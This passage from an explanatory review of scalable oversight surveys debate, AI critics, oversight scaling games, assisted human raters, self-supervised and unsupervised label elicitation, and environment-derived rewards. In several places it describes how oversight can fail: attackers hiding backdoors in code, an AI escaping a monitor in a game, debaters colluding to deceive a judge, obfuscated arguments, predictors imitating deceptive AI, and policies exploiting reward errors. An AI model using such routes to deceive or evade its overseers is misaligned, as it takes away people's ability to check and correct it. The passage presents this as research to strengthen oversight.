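| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
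| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate therefore produced better reward labels for three pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. In the successful pairs, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a policy learns from every wrong answer that earns a reward.

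Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and judges often just summarised its objection. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may be the real cause.

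Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a developer who needs only a label could stop after one critique.

These conditions matter for tasks beyond human ability. On such tasks, a critic will easily beat an unaided person, which meets the first condition. But the second requires that the person can check the critic's objection. An engineer can run the input that supposedly crashes a program, but a person told that a proposed drug will damage the liver may have to trust the critic.

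### When the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, using four games played by language models. In Debate, a judge had to pick the true side after three rounds without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malicious change in a program and another inspected the program. In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a secret killer among them. In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping in a story narrated by a third model.

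They rated skill at each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent wins about 91 per cent of games. The measure of general ability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In Debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not win more often on the main set of questions. Backdoor Code was less encouraging, because extra ability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors. However, the stronger attackers gained mainly by writing backdoors that worked, and were no better at hiding them.

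An overseer can also cross a large gap in steps, by helping to align a slightly stronger model that then oversees the next one. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, but the target is 500 points more capable, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and has a 15 per cent chance of winning. With two equal steps, the overseer at each step is 50 points behind and has a 43 per cent chance of winning, which raises the overall chance of success to only 18 per cent. Three steps lower this to 16 per cent, because every step has to succeed.

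Engels and colleagues estimated that, with the best number of steps, the chance of success across a 400-point gap was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 in Mafia, 10.0 in Backdoor Code and 9.4 in Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin in Debate would be right half the time, so by this estimate the debate itself contributed almost nothing. In all four games, the chance of success generally fell as the gap grew.

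These figures come from lines fitted to simple games, and the stepwise estimates assume that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. The opponents also misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for any real system, but the trend is a problem for any plan that relies on weak overseers keeping up with stronger systems.

### People with an AI assistant

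Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested assistance on fact-checking, a task that raters already do. The 1,918 sentences to be checked came from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI checker that searched the web was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and people's majority verdicts were right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

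They then tried different ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86 per cent accurate when the verdict was correct, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. A one-turn debate, in which raters saw two opposing AI arguments, neither helped nor hurt.

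Combining the AI checker with people who had seen the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Some of the last two percentage points of that gain may come from practice, because the experiment was open to people who had done the task before. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that combining them with the AI checker gave 90.3 per cent accuracy. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

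Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people harder questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The participants knew that the AI helping them was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to a language model. They were right 71 per cent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

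Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for up to about 20 minutes. Half received an AI-written list of points to investigate and were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without the list. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

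The difference between the two projects fits what Elasky and colleagues found about AI judges. Jain and colleagues' raters could read a quotation and see whether it supported a sentence, but few people can resolve a question about Lojban grammar in 20 minutes. Some participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study did catch the model's errors by asking the same question in several ways until it contradicted itself. That may stop working with stronger models, which could be wrong without contradicting themselves.

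### Experts who judge only their own field

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such rejections, even if nobody knows the right answers.

For a question with K possible answers, the method picks one answer at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is correct. Suppose the expert says no. If the AI's answer is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one the expert rejected. The AI's accuracy is therefore

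A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the rejected answer. With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Rejections carry less information than correct answers, so developers need 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about four in this example. It rises to about 70 with 16 options (K) and an AI that is right a fifth of the time (A), which are roughly the conditions of one test on Japanese company reports.

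Yin and colleagues also used the rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models into agents. The agents it found beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. But the researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so these experts never made a mistake. The method also needs a list of possible answers, each belonging to somebody's field. If two components that are harmless on their own cause a fire when they run together, the engineers responsible for each might both truthfully say that the fault isn't theirs.

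### Feedback on long behaviour

A rater who can judge each of a robot's movements may still not have time to watch an eight-hour shift. Yan and Lipton (2024) study this problem in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that people can rate only pieces of behaviour below a certain length. Their agent has a high-level policy that chooses subgoals, such as clearing the table, and a low-level policy that carries them out.

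If raters give numerical scores, Yan and Lipton's algorithm can learn the whole task from ratings of the short pieces. Its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it learns. If raters only make comparisons, they have to give feedback on both the pieces and the overall plan, probably because comparing two ways of clearing the table doesn't show whether the robot should have been clearing it at all. For the kitchen robot, a rater could compare short clips of each chore and separately compare plans for the evening. The work is theoretical, and it leaves open whether a real shift can be fully divided into separate chores, since a robot might do each chore perfectly but track mud through the house between them.

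### Persuasion, hidden flaws and shared mistakes

The most obvious objection to debate is that a false answer may be more persuasive than a true one. Supporters of debate reply that the opponent gains by exposing the falsehood. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, since stronger debaters did not win more often in their main test. But Engels and colleagues also warn that debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to defend even if they are false. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels from debate. A policy trained against those labels for a long time could learn which wrong answers both the critic and the judge miss, just as policies learn to exploit the errors of ordinary reward models.

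A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long and complicated that its flaw is hard to find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address it. One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't need to find the exact flaw. They prove that this works under certain conditions, but the proof is about idealised debaters and doesn't show that trained models will meet those conditions.

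Errors that the judge shares with the system it judges are harder to catch. Models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and an AI critic will not flag a mistake that it would make itself. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, which erred mostly by approving wrong answers. Adding a judge that makes different mistakes can help, which is why people improved on the AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study. But that system consulted people only when the AI had low confidence, so they would never have checked a false claim that the AI confidently rated true.

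### With nobody in the room

Most of these methods help a rater who is present but cannot judge the work. They do less for a rater who is away:

| Method | Kind of missing rater it mainly addresses | Can it run with nobody present? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Cannot judge | Only through the trained reward model |
| Iterated amplification | Cannot judge | Yes, after distillation |
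| Debate and critics | Cannot judge; sometimes sees only part | Only with an AI judge |
| AI feedback from principles | Too few raters; absent rater | Yes |
| Sending unsure cases to people | Too few raters | Only for cases where the AI is confident |
| Partitioned supervision | Cannot judge outside one field | No |
| Hierarchical feedback | Too slow to watch everything | Only through what the policy has learned |

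Debate can help with partial observation when a debater points to evidence that the judge hasn't seen, as in the experiments with hidden texts. It can't help if neither debater has the evidence, as with the hidden bruises in the packed peaches.

Developers who want to use assisted judgement in an empty house have to put it into a model beforehand, either by training a reward model on the verdicts or by sending an AI judge along with the robot. The verdicts may be much better than an unaided rater's, but the model still has to apply them to situations that nobody judged. For example, if every debate about wiring concerned dry rooms, the model has to guess when the robot reaches a flooded cellar, and premise 4 applies to that guess too.

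## Self-supervised learning as an alternative

Debate and AI feedback improve the judgments that a system learns from, while self-supervised learning doesn't need judgments. The system learns to predict hidden or future parts of its data from the rest, so the data provide the correct answers. It can therefore learn from a recording of an empty house or from a signal that people can't sense.

### Learning by filling gaps

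A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Training minimises

loss = −log P(the word that actually came next)

averaged over a huge collection of text. If the model gave the right word a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. At 1 per cent it is 4.6. To keep the loss low across recipes, court judgments and family quarrels, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal about what people approve of.

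Self-supervised learning on images usually involves hiding part of the picture and training a model to predict it. Some methods predict the missing pixels, which uses much of the training on details like the exact position of each blade of grass. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a representation of the hidden part, which is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from it. V-JEPA does this for video by hiding regions of the frame over a stretch of time.

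*World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It correctly identified the action in 77.3 per cent of clips on a standard test of motion. On kitchen videos, its top five predictions included the cook's next action about 40 per cent of the time. Both scores required a small classifier trained on labelled clips, because the video model had learned to tell movements apart but not what they are called.

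The same exercise works for lidar, touch and force, because the next reading is always available as the answer. This removes much of the difficulty behind premise 2, but only for acquiring knowledge. A robot that records its grip force and the sound of the room can learn that glasses crack above a certain force. It predicts the crack and the safe grip equally well, but the loss doesn't measure which outcome is better.

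Text does contain people's views about broken glasses, so a language model learns that people dislike them. But it also learns to continue text by people who boast about breaking them. Prediction teaches a system what the world is like and what people tend to say or do, but the system's objective has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have proposed several sources for that objective, and they describe very different methods as self-supervised or unsupervised.

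### A predictor with no goals

One option is to train the model only to predict, and to get useful work from it by choosing what it predicts. Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues made the case for this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). For example, a user who wants a proof supplies the start of a page on which a careful mathematician proves the theorem, and the model predicts the rest. A system that only predicts has no reason to seek power or resist correction, so it may be safer than one trained to achieve results.

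Problems arise when users ask for work that few people could produce, such as a very difficult proof. Suppose that, by the model's estimates, AI systems write 1 per cent of web pages, and such a proof appears on one AI page in 100 and one human page in 100,000. By those estimates, there is about a 91 per cent chance that an AI wrote a page containing such a proof. An accurate predictor will then write what an AI would write, and if it predicts that future AI systems will be deceptive, it may imitate a deceptive one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a situation in which no advanced AI exists, or asking for work that requires less ability at a time. Both remedies depend on the model treating the description as true.

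A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a bank's customers read the model's forecasts, a forecast of collapse may start the run that causes it, while a forecast that the bank will survive keeps it open. Both forecasts would be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the model gives. Training for prediction could also produce a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals.

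Robots can work in a similar way. The π∗0.6 robots produced good movements when asked for ones with a positive mark, but the marks depended on people's demonstrations and labels. A person always chooses the condition given to the model, whether it is a mark or the opening of a page.

### Planning towards a goal that someone supplies

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that separates prediction from the objective. A world model, trained by self-supervision, predicts the results of each possible action. A cost module scores these results, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest total cost. Designers write one part of the cost, called the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. The other part comes from a critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of what happens after the plan ends.

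Suppose a kitchen robot can carry all the dishes at once, with a 30 per cent chance of breaking a plate, or carry fewer and leave two dishes dirty. Each dirty dish has a penalty of 1. If a broken plate has a penalty of 5, carrying everything has an expected penalty of 1.5, compared with 2 for carrying fewer, so the robot carries everything. If a broken plate has a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for carrying everything rises to 3, so the robot carries fewer. Its world model is the same in both cases. Training on more video would improve its estimate of the 30 per cent chance, but would not teach it how many dirty dishes this family considers as bad as one broken plate.

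*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this idea to real robot arms. The researchers further trained their video model on about 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot's movements. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, performed tasks that involved grasping objects in places it had not seen, without any reward or training for those tasks.

People supplied the goals, as pictures of the scene at the stages the robot should reach. The cost of a plan was

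distance between (predicted representation, representation of the goal picture)

The planner tried many short sequences of movements in the world model, chose the one that ended closest to the goal, made the first movement and planned again. No rater judged the attempts, because the goal pictures showed what success looked like.

A goal picture helps when the rater is absent, since someone can provide a picture of a tidy kitchen before leaving for work. But the planning objective depends on which details the representation keeps, and bruised peaches are no more visible in a goal picture than in a video of the packing. A planner that compares thousands of plans may also choose one because the world model is wrong about it. This is still over-optimisation, but the error is in the world model rather than a reward model.

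### Drives in place of instructions

Someone has to specify the intrinsic cost, and a list of costs for particular objects, such as plates and dishes, will never cover everything. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, has proposed building in the drives behind human social behaviour. In his account, people learn a model of the world, and inborn drives make some of the things in it attractive or unpleasant. An AI system with similar drives might develop human-like moral intuitions and apply them to unforeseen situations. Because the drives would be part of the system, it would not need a human rater present.

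The main objection is that nobody knows how to program such a drive. Hunger is easier, because a fixed circuit can detect sugar on the tongue. But the system has to learn the concept "another person is suffering", and a designer who writes the code before learning starts can't know where in the network that concept will end up. Byrnes accepts that he does not know how to program the social drives.

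He has sketched a cruder substitute, which he doesn't rate highly. People label the moments in a large number of videos when someone is flourishing, developers train a small model to predict those labels from the system's internal activity, and the system gets a reward whenever that activity triggers the model. This method uses human raters again, and premise 4 applies again because the model may fail in situations unlike those in the videos. Even a perfect copy of human drives would leave some risk, since some people with those drives do terrible things.

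### Judgements the model already makes

A pretrained language model has read so much about honesty and good arithmetic that it may need no lessons in either. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw these judgements out without any labels. (Jiaxin Wen had also led the study of models that mislead hurried raters.) Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by

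α × Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. The weight α sets how much this term counts relative to contradictions.

The paper's illustration uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Opposite claims can't both be true, so the four can't all be labeled true, but several sets of labels remain possible. The model predicts that honesty and correct code go together as the harmless options, so the set that marks both of those claims true gets the highest score.

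Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. The search therefore starts from eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, but does so less often as the search continues. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them.

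The next table shows how accurate Llama models became after training on labels from different sources:

| Task | Correct labels | One person's labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
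| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the model's labels brought out an ability that its raters lacked. The win over human labels on helpfulness is less impressive because each training label came from one person, while the test combined the votes of four. The method therefore beat single-person labels, which are not the best human feedback available.

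Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained a reward model on these labels and ran reinforcement learning against it for 250,000 episodes. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, a reward model from Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the result shows only that the two assistants got similar average scores from the same automatic judge.

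*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. The most coherent labelling is the one with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model has already learned. Choosing it guards against fitting accidental patterns in the data, much as scientists prefer simple explanations. The paper describes the search for this labelling as unsupervised, but the whole training process as semi-supervised.

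The theory also suggests where the method should fail. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to label pairs of poems by quality. The model's labels matched this reader's preference no better than guessing would. The preference was simple, but the model had no reason to connect it with good poetry.

The method elicits preferences more easily when people have written about them, though not equally well in every country. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how different groups answer opinion surveys. On one international survey, accuracy was 71.7 per cent using examples with the model's own labels and 71.2 per cent using examples with the true labels. The method improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but it produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions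 for Brazil worse.

### When something else is easier to find than the truth

Labels can be perfectly consistent with one another and still answer the wrong question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents tests designed around this problem. It evaluates probes of a model's internal activity and a substitute for Wen's method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide.

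In one test, Canavan and colleagues added a remark to maths problems from a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that agreement is a more prominent pattern in the model than punctuation or tense, so a method that looks for the most prominent pattern finds agreement before truth.

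When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many probes of one kind avoided this.

Security tests raised a different difficulty, because a developer who wants to detect malicious commands will mostly have harmless examples. The tests measured how often a method ranked a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method got above 75 per cent. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter model, so a few easy labels from people helped more than a large unlabelled collection. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 67 per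 cent.

The methods were also about as confident on contested political claims as on arithmetic, although only the arithmetic had a right answer. Canavan and colleagues admit that some of these tests are artificial, and they did not run Wen's full method or fine-tune any model. Their warning about silent failure is still persuasive, because unsupervised labels are most useful where developers cannot check the answers, so they could not tell if the method had picked out political leaning.

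### Rewarding confidence

Wen's search chooses its labels before reinforcement learning begins. A simpler approach rewards the model for its confidence as it trains. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. Other versions give the model a larger reward when it assigns a higher probability to its own words.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the majority, and λ the strength of the penalty on drift. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new share would be

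p × e^(1/λ) / (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

With λ = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent in three rounds. The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so if a wrong answer began at 40 per cent and the right one at 30, the right answer would fall to 3.5 per cent after the three rounds. Real training moves only part of this distance in each round, but in the same direction.

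The method can help a model whose most common answer is usually right. In the experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it did as well on three competition tests as a copy rewarded for correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Across five methods of this type, performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting tried. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

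The methods failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

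Performance stayed stable for 600 steps when the model trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. The model improved on other tests even after training on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong. He and colleagues think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that becoming more decisive helps it on other problems where its first preference is right. Developers could therefore use the method for brief training on a small set of problems. They could also use the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from ordinary training with correct answers, because among seven models, those that lasted longer gained more.

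This result is discouraging for a system that works alone. Confidence is the one reward that is always available, because it requires no person, camera or answer key. But a robot that kept learning from it for months would be in the situation where these methods broke down. Its reward would keep rising while its work got worse, and nobody would be there to notice. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and a task like clearing a table doesn't produce a final number to match.

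### One altered word in a caption

Most of this evidence comes from text, but in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained reward models to judge pictures without preference labels. They altered captions from the web by changing details, such as making a red fence blue, or by replacing the last sentences with ones from another picture's caption. The reward models learned to score the original caption above the altered one. A computer can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

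The team left the vision-language model unchanged and trained only a linear head, which computes

score = w · h

where h is the average of the model's internal activity over the words of the answer, and w is a list of weights. For the smallest model, w has just 2,048 numbers. The head read an intermediate layer of the network, which in one comparison worked 5.8 percentage points better than the last layer. The researchers used a benchmark with human labels to find the best layer, so people's preferences did enter at that point.

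With a 32-billion-parameter model, the head beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks. On VL-RewardBench, the head was right on 81 per cent of the hallucination questions, which make up most of the benchmark, but only 47.5 per cent of the general ones, slightly worse than guessing. Training on altered captions had made it better at detecting false details but had done little to help it predict which answers people like. On the one benchmark where the team also prompted the underlying model to judge answers directly, that model beat the head by 4.7 points.

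Before retraining, the head did not reduce hallucinations when it chose among 16 captions from the same model. The gains came from another round of training, on 3,462 pairs of the models' own outputs. For captions, an automatic check marked which ones mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Choosing with the retrained head produced the 5.1-point fall in hallucination mentioned earlier, compared with the models' default captions, and a 4.1-point fall on prompts kept out of training. The same check was used to label the training captions and to measure the final results, and it relies on lists of objects that people had compiled for those pictures.

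Image generation showed a similar pattern. A generator made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each picture matched its prompt. A randomly chosen picture matched 76.5 per cent of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector raised this by 5.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 10.3. Choosing with a head trained only on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

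In both cases the head only selected from finished outputs. The team also trained the captioning model itself on pairs of its own answers. This reduced hallucination from 44.6 to 41.4 per cent with pairs labelled by the check, and to 41.2 per cent with pairs chosen at random. Pairs chosen by a head reduced it to 39.0 per cent but also shortened the captions, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the choice of pairs mattered.

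### The values in the list of edits

The linear head learns its values from the alterations. With a simple penalty on large weights, the optimal w points along the average difference between the original and altered captions, and pairs that the head still tends to get wrong count more in that average.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the alterations change a colour and 20 per cent change a number, and that the model registers each kind of error in a separate part of h. At the start of training, the head learns to penalise a wrong colour four times as heavily as a wrong number. The gap narrows as colours become easy, but it doesn't close. It exists because the list of words to swap had more colours in it, not because anyone decided that colours matter more. For a person counting tablets in a photograph, a wrong number matters more than a wrong colour.

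Something similar happened with the two reward models from Li and colleagues, which tied at about 60 per cent on a benchmark but differed in judging hallucinations. The team had ranked the altered captions by how much each change lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits a picture. They trained one reward model on the quarter with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest. The model trained on large drops was right about hallucinations 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the other. On reasoning, it did worse, scoring 56.8 per cent to the other's 63.4 per cent.

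The difference between the two heads was partly accidental. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and in 43 per cent of the pairs the altered word came after that point, so the change had no effect on CLIP's output. The small-drop head learned from those pairs, so its priorities depended partly on how far into the caption the altered word appeared.

The same method can produce opposite preferences in different models. The head on a 2-billion-parameter model tended to favour shorter answers, while the head on an 8-billion-parameter model tended to favour longer ones. On a set of safety questions where length indicated the correct answer, the smaller model's head scored 99.8 per cent and the larger model's scored 18.7 per cent. Human raters have biases too, but a developer can ask them why they chose an answer. To discover a head's preferences, the developer has to think of the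 right test and have trusted answers to score it against.

### Who still decides

Of these proposals, Wen's method comes closest to replacing the rater, because the model makes the judgments that people used to make, and makes some of them better. Confidence rewards also remove people from the scoring, but they work only while the answer the model is most confident in tends to be right. In the other proposals, people make their choices earlier, by choosing the opening of a page, a goal picture, the penalty for a broken plate, the code for a drive or a list of words to swap.

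Moving the choice helps in practice because people can take their time over it, and a robot can then use the result in a house with no one there to rate it. It helps less when people cannot judge the work. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles that the model applies and to check, with AI help if necessary, that it understands them as intended. For a task beyond human ability, people would have the same difficulty with that check as they have with judging the work.

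Premise 5 is therefore too strong where pretraining has already covered what a rater would say. For example, no household needs to teach a modern system that people don't want their plates broken. But pretraining can't teach a system a preference that nobody has written down, such as the taste for poems about the sun. A robot can learn from a million hours of video that clean plates go in a cupboard, but someone in the house will still have to tell it which cupboard to use.

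## Rewards taken from the environment

A system can also learn from the results of its actions. A dishwashing robot could get its reward from a sensor that measures how much dirt is left on the plates. Nobody has to be there to judge the robot's behaviour.

The strictest version is a verifiable reward, in which an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, determines whether the output is correct. Grounded rewards are a broader group that includes any signal from the environment itself, such as energy use, exam results or a resting heart rate. Unlike a proof check, a heart rate reading doesn't establish whether an output is correct, so someone still has to decide how much a lower rate is worth.

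### One program, two kinds of feedback

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, the middle value when the numbers are in order. In RLHF, raters who compare programs without running them may prefer a tidy one that gives wrong answers, and the reward model will learn that preference.

With a verifiable reward, developers write tests instead. One test might give the program the list 7, 1, 4 and check that it returns 4. A computer runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. This avoids using a reward model, which could score an unfamiliar program wrongly, so a program that uses a method no rater has seen still gets the full reward if it passes.

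One common training method then compares several programs written for the same task:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two programs out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that passed have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes programs like those two more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing.

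The tests can also miss errors. Suppose a program has to find the median of a list, and every test uses a list with an odd number of values. When a list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the two middle ones, but a program that returns just one of them still passes every test and earns the same reward as a correct program. Developers now use their judgement to write the tests instead of rating the programs, and training repeats any mistake in the tests thousands of times.

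*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which approving wrong answers generally did more damage than rejecting correct ones. Consistent wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, while a pattern of wrong approvals that the policy could exploit sometimes stopped progress or caused a collapse. The paper also cites cases where random rewards improved a model's performance, partly because of what it had already learned in pretraining, so a better score after training doesn't prove that the reward measured the right thing.

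Some automatic checks still need a person for every task. A computer can compare an answer to a maths problem with the answer key, but someone had to supply the key. A proof checker needs no key and can check any number of new proofs of a theorem, but it cannot verify that the formal statement of the theorem matches what the mathematician meant.

### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument for grounded rewards is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025). According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton had argued earlier that the biggest advances in AI come from systems that use massive computing power to improve themselves, with little built-in human knowledge. The 2025 essay applies a similar idea to the source of the reward.

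Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that existing data do not contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. Human feedback has a similar limit because raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it down may be wrong about how the cake would taste, and a system trained on those marks will not learn to suggest that recipe.

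They say that prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That is too strong as a general rule, because students in the weak-to-strong experiments often outperformed their supervisors. But the students made only small gains on reward modelling, which suggests that human judgement may still limit a system a great deal.

They next claim that experience has no such limit, because a system generates better data as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, many of them written by mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier program, AlphaZero, discovered new strategies for chess and Go.

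These successes came from tasks with exact rules and results that were easy to check. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not carry over from simulations to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. The evidence from language models is mixed. Some studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues found that verifiable rewards made models quicker to find answers they could already produce but reduced the range of problems they solved. In another, long training extended that range on some difficult coding tasks, but gains levelled off on others.

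Silver and Sutton then argue that the world has plenty of signals to learn from, including costs, error rates, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. People can provide some of them. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is giving human feedback, but that feedback measures a consequence instead of predicting one. This helps when raters can't judge a proposal but can recognise a good result, though it still requires someone to be there to judge the result.

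No single signal covers everything a user might want, so the last step is to use the user's feedback to select and combine signals. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later reports dissatisfaction, the network would change how it combines these measurements.

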